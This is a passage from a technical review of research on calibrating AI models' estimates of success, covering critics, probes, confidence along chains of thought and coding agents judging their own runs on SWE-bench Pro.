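A separate test on the same policy and kind of problem shows how much this mattered. The table compares probes that each used only one kind of input.

| Input to the probe | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the problem | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Uncertainty about each next token | 0.152 | 0.780 |
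| Length of the attempt | 0.251 | 0.494 |

Like the critic, the probe in the top row was given no attempt to read. Its error was slightly lower than the critic's 0.262, but its correlation was also slightly lower. The two tests may not have used exactly the same data, but most of the probe's advantage over the critic evidently came from reading an attempt.

The critic also had only 4,096 training examples, which is very few for a network with 4 billion parameters. The probe had the same number, which is plenty for a linear formula. Across four policies and five datasets, the probe had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. The critic had the lower error in the other four, all on coding or instruction following.

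A success rate measured from only eight attempts is noisy. If every problem had a true success rate of 0.5, a perfect predictor would still have an average error of 0.137 against the measured rates. Many real problems are easier to predict than that, but the probe's true error is probably well below the measured 0.141.

The probe that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained in 2025 supports a similar point about intermediate answers. It could save tokens only because the model had kept generating text after reaching answers that could be identified as correct from its activations. A model can therefore contain information that it doesn't use and hasn't been asked to state.

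The untrained Qwen3-8B-Base may have given such poor ratings in Shan and colleagues' experiment because it lacked the relevant information, or because it couldn't turn that information into a number from 0 to 10. A probe on the same model and the same states could help tell these explanations apart. But a probe learns from outcomes, so its success would show only that a trained predictor can extract the information, and a prompt might still fail to.

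### Getting the direction of change right

A critic can estimate a solution's chance of success roughly correctly and still misjudge which steps improved it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *TPPO* at five stages of training Qwen3-8B-Base. They took solutions to 64 problems, marked nine points in each, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and ran 128 continuations from every point to get a Monte Carlo value. They then checked whether the critic's value and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction between neighbouring points.

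A standard PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, while guessing would give about 50%. In one solution, the policy correctly reached sin² x = 0 but then gave x = 0 as the only solution, omitting the other multiples of π. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, but the critic's value rose by 0.036.

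Noise makes this test harder. Even with 128 continuations at each point, the difference between two values near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, and many steps change the value by less than that. But noise can't be the main reason for the standard critic's low accuracy. With the policy held fixed, Wang and colleagues found that the critic was right on 50.7% of all changes and only 51.1% of those that were large relative to their sampling noise.

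They propose a critic built around changes in value. Suppose a solution has a value V, and the policy then writes a particular token. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success are multiplied by the ratio of how likely that token was in continuations that succeed to how likely it was in those that fail. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

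For example, if the odds are even and the next token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The TPPO critic outputs one number for each token, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. It learns only from final outcomes, so the individual numbers may not match the true ratios.

With the policy held fixed, this critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% on the clearer changes. This is better than the standard critic but still close to guessing. Policies trained with it nevertheless did much better, with the 8-billion-parameter model averaging 45.9% on mathematics benchmarks, against 37.5% with ordinary PPO.

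Better direction alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. In these runs, each token's credit was the final outcome minus the critic's value, so the overall level of the values also mattered. Wang and colleagues found that the new critic's values were closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position they checked on AIME problems.

This also helps reconcile the evidence about critics, because values that mainly reflect a problem's difficulty are a good baseline for training, as in Shen and colleagues' runs, but a poor guide to individual steps.

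### Values that fall in the wrong place

Looking for the point where the critic's value drops can be a misleading way to find the mistake in a failed solution, even if the critic is calibrated. The value may fall when the solution reveals a problem rather than when the policy makes the mistake.

Suppose a policy makes a sign error in 40 of 100 solutions to a problem. The other 60 solutions succeed 90% of the time. In half of the flawed solutions, the policy later gets an impossible result and flags the contradiction, and it recovers in 20% of these. In the other half, it never flags a problem and always fails. The critic can't detect the sign error but can interpret a line such as "this length is negative, so something is wrong".

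| Point in a solution where the policy notices | True value | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sign error | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Just after the sign error | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| After noticing the contradiction | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The critic is perfectly calibrated at each of these points. Just after the line where the sign error can occur, it rates all 100 solutions 0.58, and 58 of them succeed. It rates the 20 solutions with a visible contradiction 0.20, and 4 of them succeed. These are the best values it could give, given what it can detect.

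But the critic's value falls only at the line where the policy identified a problem, and that line doubled the true chance of success. Anyone using the fall to locate the error would pick the wrong step. A training method that credited each step with the change in the critic's value would penalize the policy for checking its work.

Critics can also react late to progress. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the critic's value rose sharply when a solution matched its calculated result, 0.1622, to a nearby option, 0.1614. Most of the work behind that result was already done, but the match made it easy to see that the solution would probably succeed. It is harder to say how often critics react late to errors, because the points in Wang and colleagues' test were a tenth of a solution apart, too far to separate a mistake from its discovery a few lines later.

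More accurate values wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because even the true value barely falls after a mistake that the policy nearly always corrects, as Ding and colleagues' labels showed.

Wu and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by reading the PPO critic's value only at the last token of a response, where it amounts to confidence in the answer. They found the critic to be a strong baseline for estimating that confidence. When they trained a model to flag individual uncertain claims, they had it rate only the steps of the final written solution, not its private reasoning.

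## Asking for confidence along a chain of thought

Answer confidence and value can differ before a response ends. Still, in the main experiments where researchers ask a model for a number partway through its reasoning, without training it to give one, they ask about the answer it would give at that moment. Many of these experiments use reasoning models, which developers train to try alternatives and check their work in a long chain of thought before answering.

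### The answer now and the answer later

Suppose a model working on a multiple-choice problem with five options has set up the right equations but hasn't solved them. If it had to answer now, it would be guessing, with a 20% chance of being right. If it carries on, it has an 80% chance of finishing correctly. The perfectly calibrated reply is therefore 20% to "How likely is your answer to be right?" and 80% to "How likely are you to finish correctly?" A search program that used the 20% as the value of the state would drop a promising solution.

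Researchers test what a model would answer partway through its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off and adding text that makes it answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls this forced answer completion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports such a test on 200 school-level word problems. A model with 3 billion parameters was right 2% of the time after its first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% when it finished. The average value of its states, meaning their chance of leading to a correct final answer, was 56% throughout, because the values at each step must average out to the overall success rate. So after one step, the accuracy of the current answer was 54 percentage points below the average value.

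Part of this gap comes from the interruption. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes points from which a model succeeds if it continues freely but fails if it has to answer immediately. In about 30% of the failures analysed there, the model gave an intermediate result, such as a partial sum, as its answer. The gap closes towards the end of the chain, when a request for the answer comes at a natural place.

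The value can also be lower than the answer confidence, since a model may have a correct answer and then abandon it as it continues reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examines 379 points in solutions to competition problems where an immediate answer would have been right. Across four fresh continuations from each point, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). The calibrated answer confidence at these points is therefore 100%, while the average value is about 96%.

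A prompt can specify which probability the model should estimate. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) trains a reader model on both kinds of question, including "What is the probability that continuing from this state ends with a correct answer?" and "Would an answer forced at this state be correct?"

### Confidence at eleven points in a chain

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. The comparison used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

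The prompt told each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence in it and choose one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). It defined each phrase as a range of probabilities that the answer is correct.

The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The true count may differ slightly, because the published tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, although their accuracy was nearly the same. Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two phrases for more than 80% of the questions.

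A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model and still be poorly calibrated. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen got 49.1% of the answers right and had a Brier score of 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.250 it would have scored by giving 49% as its confidence every time.

The reasoning models' calibration advantage also depended on the form of the reply. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare number instead of a phrase with a range, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.184, close to the ordinary model's 0.195, and its ECE on NonambigQA was slightly worse than the ordinary model's. But the reasoning models still had a higher AUROC in all eight comparisons on the factual sets, so their advantage in ranking right answers above wrong ones seems more robust than their advantage in calibration.

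To see how confidence develops, the team took finished chains of thought and cut each one at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%. After each cut they added an end-of-reasoning marker and the word "Answer:", and the model gave an answer and a confidence phrase. They fitted a straight line to each measure. The table shows the average change in each measure on TriviaQA for each further tenth of the chain.

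| Reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | +0.003 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| GLM-Z1 | +0.009 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| EXAONE-Deep | +0.006 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | +0.004 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

The reasoning models' confidence estimates tended to improve on both ECE and AUROC, though Qwen3's fall in ECE wasn't statistically significant. Over a whole chain, the AUROC of GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep rose substantially, by about 0.26. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and some became less well calibrated.

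Yoon and colleagues made these cuts only on the factual sets, because accuracy there changes little when reasoning stops early. This was a sensible way to separate changes in confidence from changes in ability. But a model's current answer was then usually about as likely to be correct as its final one, so answer confidence and value were nearly equal. In the middle of a mathematics problem, the two could be as far apart as 20% and 80%, and the experiment doesn't show which one the model's stated number would be closer to.

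### Taking out the second thoughts

Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of the reasoning mattered. In one version of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, they had GPT-4.1 remove expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, they had it remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the text that supported the final answer. In a third, they cut the passage about R1-Distill-Qwen's own confidence. They then gave R1-Distill-Qwen each altered chain and asked again for its answer and confidence.

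| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No discussion of confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
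| No reasoning at all | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without alternatives and backtracking in its reasoning, the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning. Its ability to rate right answers above wrong ones declined less, and on NonambigQA it kept most of the improvement from reasoning. Removing the expressions of doubt made the model overconfident but improved this ability. On TriviaQA, it then rated almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers rated 95% were generally right.

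The team concludes that exploring alternatives makes confidence accurate. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the edit left only arguments for the answer, and any reader given only those would tend to be too sure. In a printed example about a Danish order of chivalry, the original chain considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, while the edited one has three sentences in favour of Denmark. The results clearly show that the stated confidence depends on the doubts and alternatives in the text. A comparison that removed the same amount of other material would help show whether exploration matters beyond that.

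Two more tests support the view that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Adding "Wait" to the end of a chain to make the models continue didn't reliably improve calibration. But ordinary models became better calibrated on both factual sets when the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's exploratory reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

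Second thoughts can make a model more confident without improving its chance of success. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured their effect on the chance of success. Whenever one of eight models wrote a word such as "wait" or "hmm", they compared eight continuations from just after the word with eight from just before it, banning such words in the second set. Small models used these words often, but the words raised the chance of success more in larger models. They helped mainly when at least some continuations could already succeed. A "wait" is therefore weak evidence about whether a solution will succeed unless the judge knows which model wrote it.

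*Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues, 2025) smooths out sudden changes in confidence between steps. One of its rules caps each step's confidence at a fixed margin above the lowest earlier one. With an older 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese entrance-exam mathematics, this rule gave an ECE of 0.107, compared with 0.324 for a single rating based on token probabilities. The cap suits an overconfident model that is judging its answer, but it would be a bad rule for values, which should jump when a model finds the key idea.

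### When more thinking raised overconfidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, seem to have found the opposite of Yoon's team. They gave 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reports' authors had rated their confidence in each statement from "low" to "very high", and the model had to guess the rating. As its thinking limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence relative to the scientists' ratings rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar set of cancer-hazard classifications, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

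These results don't conflict with the findings on cut chains, because they measure different things. Yoon's team measured how likely a model thought its own answer was to be right. In the climate test, the model's answer was a guess at how confident scientists were in a statement. If Gemini guesses "very high" for a statement marked "medium", it is wrong about the scientists' view, but nobody asked how sure it was of its guess. It might have said 40%, which would have been well calibrated, because its guesses were right between 36% and 45% of the time.

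The test may largely measure whether the model has information about the published marks. With web search, its accuracy rose to 88.3%, presumably because the reports print each mark directly after the statement. Accuracy also did not fall steadily with more thinking. It was 41.7% with no thinking, 45.0% at the best setting, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens, each with a standard error of nearly 3 points.

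The climate result may still matter for models that judge unfinished solutions. When GPT-5 rates a small model's work, it too is rating something other than its own answer, and such ratings might also drift upwards with more thinking.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, measure a model's confidence in its own answers and argue that too much reasoning inflates it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions. But the expected calibration error (ECE) they report fell as the reasoning budget grew, from 0.104 at about 128 tokens to 0.050 at 512 and 0.015 at 2,048, which would indicate better calibration. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These two results can't both be right, because the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the experiment can't settle whether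 too much reasoning inflates confidence.

### Before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) provides better evidence that solving a problem can make confidence worse. Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first saw a question and estimated its chance of solving it, but was told not to attempt a solution. It then answered the question, saw the question and its answer together, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The estimate before solving is about the value of the starting state, and the estimate after solving is answer confidence.

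| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
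| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude gained most on mathematics, where its estimates before solving ranked the problems no better than chance. Its calibration on logic puzzles became clearly worse, and Kale suggests that a long argument can create false certainty. GPT-5.4's calibration improved most on the same puzzles, but its AUROC hardly changed. The model probably gave lower numbers after solving without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

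The settings may have made the estimates before solving look worse than they should. Kale limited every output to 450 tokens, which is short for a difficult puzzle, and the prompt didn't mention the limit. A model that expected more room could have judged its ability accurately and still been far too confident about what it would achieve in 450 tokens. The policy was again not fully specified, even though the model was predicting its own success.

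The two estimates concern different things, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal, and *CALIBER* (2026) trains them with separate targets.

### Commitment to an answer

Even if a model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness, it may reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

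The experiment had three stages, each in a separate call to the model. The model first answered a multiple-choice question, with no mention of the later stages. It then received the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. Finally, it received both again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The standard prompt for this choice warned that some questions had no correct option. A version without the warning gave similar results.

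Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each set of ratings. One measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. Across four models that answered without reasoning, on two sets of questions, the ratings predicted the decision to give or withhold an answer better than they predicted correctness in all eight cases, by a median of 0.13. The median difference was only 0.02 for probabilities taken from the answer's tokens and calibrated on other questions. Across four reasoning models and four sets of questions, the ratings predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 0.16.

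A difference like this can arise even if the ratings are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model rates half its answers 0.9 and half 0.6, both ratings are calibrated, and it gives only the answers rated 0.9. The ratings then predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1.0 but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers rated 0.9 are wrong and most rated 0.6 are right. The difference is 0.30, larger than any that Kumaran found for these ratings in the eight cases without reasoning.

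Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment and separate from any evidence about the answer.

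But what remains of the rating after removing the token probabilities could also come from a shared mistake. A model might form one flawed belief about whether its answer is right, then use it both to choose a rating and to decide whether to abstain. The remainder would again predict the decision and not correctness, but the rating would still be the model's estimate of correctness, though a poor one. Under either explanation, the rating is better evidence of what the model will do with its answer than of whether the answer is right.

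Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden states from just after it had answered, before it had seen the prompt about abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the decision to abstain depends only on the model and its prompt, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. An intervention provides stronger evidence of a link between confidence and abstention. Changing the activations in the direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of that direction shared with token probabilities.

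The experiment tested finished answers, so it doesn't show what a model reports halfway through a chain. Models do seem to grow more committed to an answer along the way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a model for images and text assigned to its eventual answer, which rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Rising confidence is therefore little evidence that a chain is going well. The cut-chain results on factual questions are better evidence, because the ratings also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

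### Separate signals inside the model

A model's activations may also contain better information about its chances of success than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations before it began answering. That share is the Monte Carlo value of the starting state. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

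Both probes worked, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activations. The cosine between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04. This alone is weak evidence that the signals are separate, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for each quantity. The average angles between the two groups were 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random groups. This makes it more likely that the two signals are separate, at least in models of this size.

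They also report that reasoning makes the directions for high confidence and high accuracy oppose each other. The cosine between the two reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything. The change must therefore come from the wording of the request, and it can't show what happens to confidence as a chain of thought grows.

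Miao and Ungar used information in the activations to improve the calibration of the model's stated confidence. They used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then adjusted the activations to move the stated confidence towards it. On competition mathematics, this reduced Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.360 to 0.107. A better prompt might not have brought out the information in the activations.

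*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) extends such probes into the chain of thought to predict whether the model will succeed. The probes could do this from the first few tokens of reasoning. The paper interprets this as the model tracking its own progress. But when the researchers balanced the problems by difficulty, the signal stayed stable as the chain grew. A measure of progress should become more informative as the model solves more of the problem, so the probes may mostly have detected how well the problem suited the model from the start.

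## Coding agents asked partway through a task

A coding agent is a language model that repairs or extends software on its own, reading files, editing them and running commands over many steps. On a benchmark, hidden tests then check whether its changes (the patch) work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of an agent's chance of success before, during and after its work on a task. These are estimates of the value of the state, unlike those in most of the chain-of-thought experiments.

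Each model made one attempt at each of the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks require changes to real software projects, averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the sampled tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

### What each judge could see

A second instance of the same model made the estimates, so the judge and the solver were equally capable. The judge had read-only access, so it could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but it couldn't see test results.

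| When the judge was asked | What it received | What it was estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | the task and the original code | value of the starting state |
| After 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | the agent's steps so far | value of an unfinished run |
| After the run | the task and the finished patch, applied to the code | confidence in a finished answer |

The prompt for unfinished runs has the judge consider whether the approach is sound, whether the agent has found the root cause and whether the agent shows signs of confusion. These questions are partly about the quality of the steps so far, so the judge's reply may mix step correctness with value. The prompt excerpts in the paper also don't name the model doing the work, so they leave the policy unspecified.

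An operator couldn't use these exact checkpoints during a live run, because the point where 75% of the steps are done can't be known until the run ends.

### Falling estimates, little information

| Model and true success rate | Checkpoint | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.35 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| | 50% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | 75% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
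| Gemini 3 Pro, 0.22 | 25% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 0.27 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| | 50% | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

GPT's mean estimate moved most of the way to its true success rate, and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both points, close to chance. Claude's mean estimate was 0.10 too high at the halfway point and 0.10 too low at 75%. If it fell steadily in between, it matched the true rate at some point. A check then would have found no overconfidence on average, even though Claude could hardly tell successes from failures.

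Claude's mean estimate fell from 0.58 at the first checkpoint to 0.37 at the second and 0.17 at the third. A judge that gave every run those same three estimates would have an AUROC of 0.5, or chance, at each checkpoint. Claude's estimates varied from run to run, but the variation had little to do with the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other. The estimate fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, whether or not the run succeeded. They call this pattern "cold feet".

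Claude's estimates fell by an average of 0.46 in successful runs and 0.38 in failed ones. Since the two averages were never more than 0.05 apart, successful runs must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind. Kaddour and colleagues call this a partial exception to their finding that the doubt is uninformative, because the size of the drop correlates with the outcome (p = 0.04). But larger drops went with success, which is the opposite of what an operator would need to stop failing runs, and the result may be due to chance because it is one of three such tests. An operator who stopped every run that Claude rated below 0.3 at the last checkpoint would probably have stopped most of the 27 that went on to succeed.

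A calibrated judge's mean estimate would have stayed the same, because all three checkpoints cover the same 100 runs. As evidence accumulates, the estimates should spread apart, rising for some runs and falling for others. A fall in the mean can correct estimates that were too high overall, but it doesn't show that the judge can now identify the runs likely to fail.

Gemini shows the opposite combination. Its AUROC rose to 0.64 while its mean was still 0.45 too high. Kaddour and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the checkpoints, but the size of the noise is easy to estimate. For a judge that guesses, with m successes and n failures, the standard error of AUROC is about

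√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

which is 0.07 for Gemini's 22 successes and 78 failures. A figure of 0.64 is therefore two standard errors above guessing, and it is the highest of nine. Claude's drop from 0.62 to 0.52 could also be noise.

### Before the work and after it

The same models also judged the tasks before the agent started and after it finished. The last row for each model shows the results when it was prompted to look for bugs first.

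| Model | Judge | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | before | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | after | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | after, finding bugs | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | before | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | after | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | after, finding bugs | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | before | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
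| | after | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | after, finding bugs | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A judge that said 50% every time, without opening a file, would have a Brier score of 0.25 and beat all nine.

For the same runs, Claude's mean estimate was 0.17 three-quarters of the way through and 0.61 once the patch was finished. This is probably because a record of unfinished work contains failed commands and changes of plan, while a finished patch looks tidy even when it is wrong. On a task about dark mode in the browser qutebrowser, the judge gave 45% beforehand because the solver might not know the exact name of a setting, then 82% after seeing a plausible patch that turned out to fail.

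All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing a patch than after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this may be because a patch anchors the judge on surface plausibility. Their conference abstract states the advantage of earlier judgements as a fact, while the preprint says only that they "tend" to discriminate better. The preprint's wording fits the data, because the 95% intervals before and after the run overlap. GPT's were 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after, and Claude's were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. If there were no real difference, three models would agree on a direction one time in four.

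The team also used 25 tasks to check whether judges favour their own model's patches. Both judges preferred GPT's patches, with the GPT judge giving them 0.74 on average against 0.51 for Gemini's, and the Gemini judge giving them 0.91 against 0.72. The team reads the GPT judge's scores as self-preference, but GPT was also the better solver, by 13 points over the 100 tasks, so both judges may have noticed that its patches were better.

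### Asking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt instructs the judge to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving its estimate. It lowered ECE for every model (from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT) but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Sometimes the bug-finding judge found a real fault. One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary judge gave this small, sensible change 85%. The patch failed, and the bug-finding judge had given it 25% after tracing the data further and finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response.

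Across all the tasks, ECE fell by about as much as the mean estimate. Both fell by 0.12 for GPT, while for Claude ECE fell by 0.13 and the mean estimate by 0.14. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have lowered ECE about as much, so the drop doesn't show that looking for bugs helped. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for good and bad patches.

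| Model | Drop for patches that passed | Drop for patches that failed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT's probability estimates for good and bad patches alike. For Gemini and Claude, it seems to have lowered them somewhat more for bad patches, and AUROC rose, but with so few tasks neither increase is statistically significant.

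Combining estimates could improve the ranking while making calibration worse. Taking the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the run produced its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst ECE, 0.44.

### Platt scaling and the base rate

If a prompt only shifts the estimates, an operator can shift them afterwards for free. Platt scaling is a standard way to do it. It turns each estimate into a score s, usually its log-odds, and replaces the estimate with

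1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Platt scaling uses the values of a and b that best fit known outcomes. Changing b moves all the estimates up or down, and changing a stretches or squeezes them. As long as a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates of finished patches from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

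This result is weaker than it sounds, because the fit would calibrate even estimates that contained no information about outcomes. In that case, the best fit would be a = 0 and b = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, which turns every estimate into the base rate of 0.35, the share of all tasks that succeed. The output would be perfectly calibrated but identical for every patch.

GPT's AUROC of 0.58 means its scores only slightly separate good patches from bad ones. If the scores for good and bad patches form two bell curves of equal width, correct recalibration would put about two-thirds of the estimates between 0.29 and 0.42. Their Brier score would be about 0.223, only slightly better than the 0.228 from answering 0.35 every time. Such estimates would help someone decide whether to give GPT this kind of task, but would be little help in deciding which patches to check.

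Kaddour and colleagues don't mention fitting a and b on a separate set of tasks or using cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The ECE of 0.01 suggests that they used the same 100 outcomes for fitting and testing. On 100 new tasks with a 35% success rate, even a judge that always gave the correct 0.35 would typically have an ECE of about 0.04, because the number of successes varies by chance. Cross-validation could also produce 0.01, because the parts together have the same success rate as the whole. Either way, the 0.01 doesn't show how well the correction would work on new tasks.

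The scaling would certainly fail if the solver improved. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of frontier models on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For a solver that succeeds 80% of the time, estimates scaled to average 0.35 would be far too low, and GPT's original mean of 0.73 would be close to right, even though the judge had not improved.

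The same pattern holds under proper cross-validation. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recalibrated the token probabilities of small coding agents and tested them on held-out tasks. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python problems, the recalibrated probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.52. Their Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 from always predicting the agent's 35.6% success rate. A hidden-state probe on the same runs had a higher ECE, 0.040, but was much more useful, with an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.179.

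### How reliable the outcomes are

The hidden tests are unreliable. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that aren't in the task description, so they reject working patches, while others accept incomplete patches.

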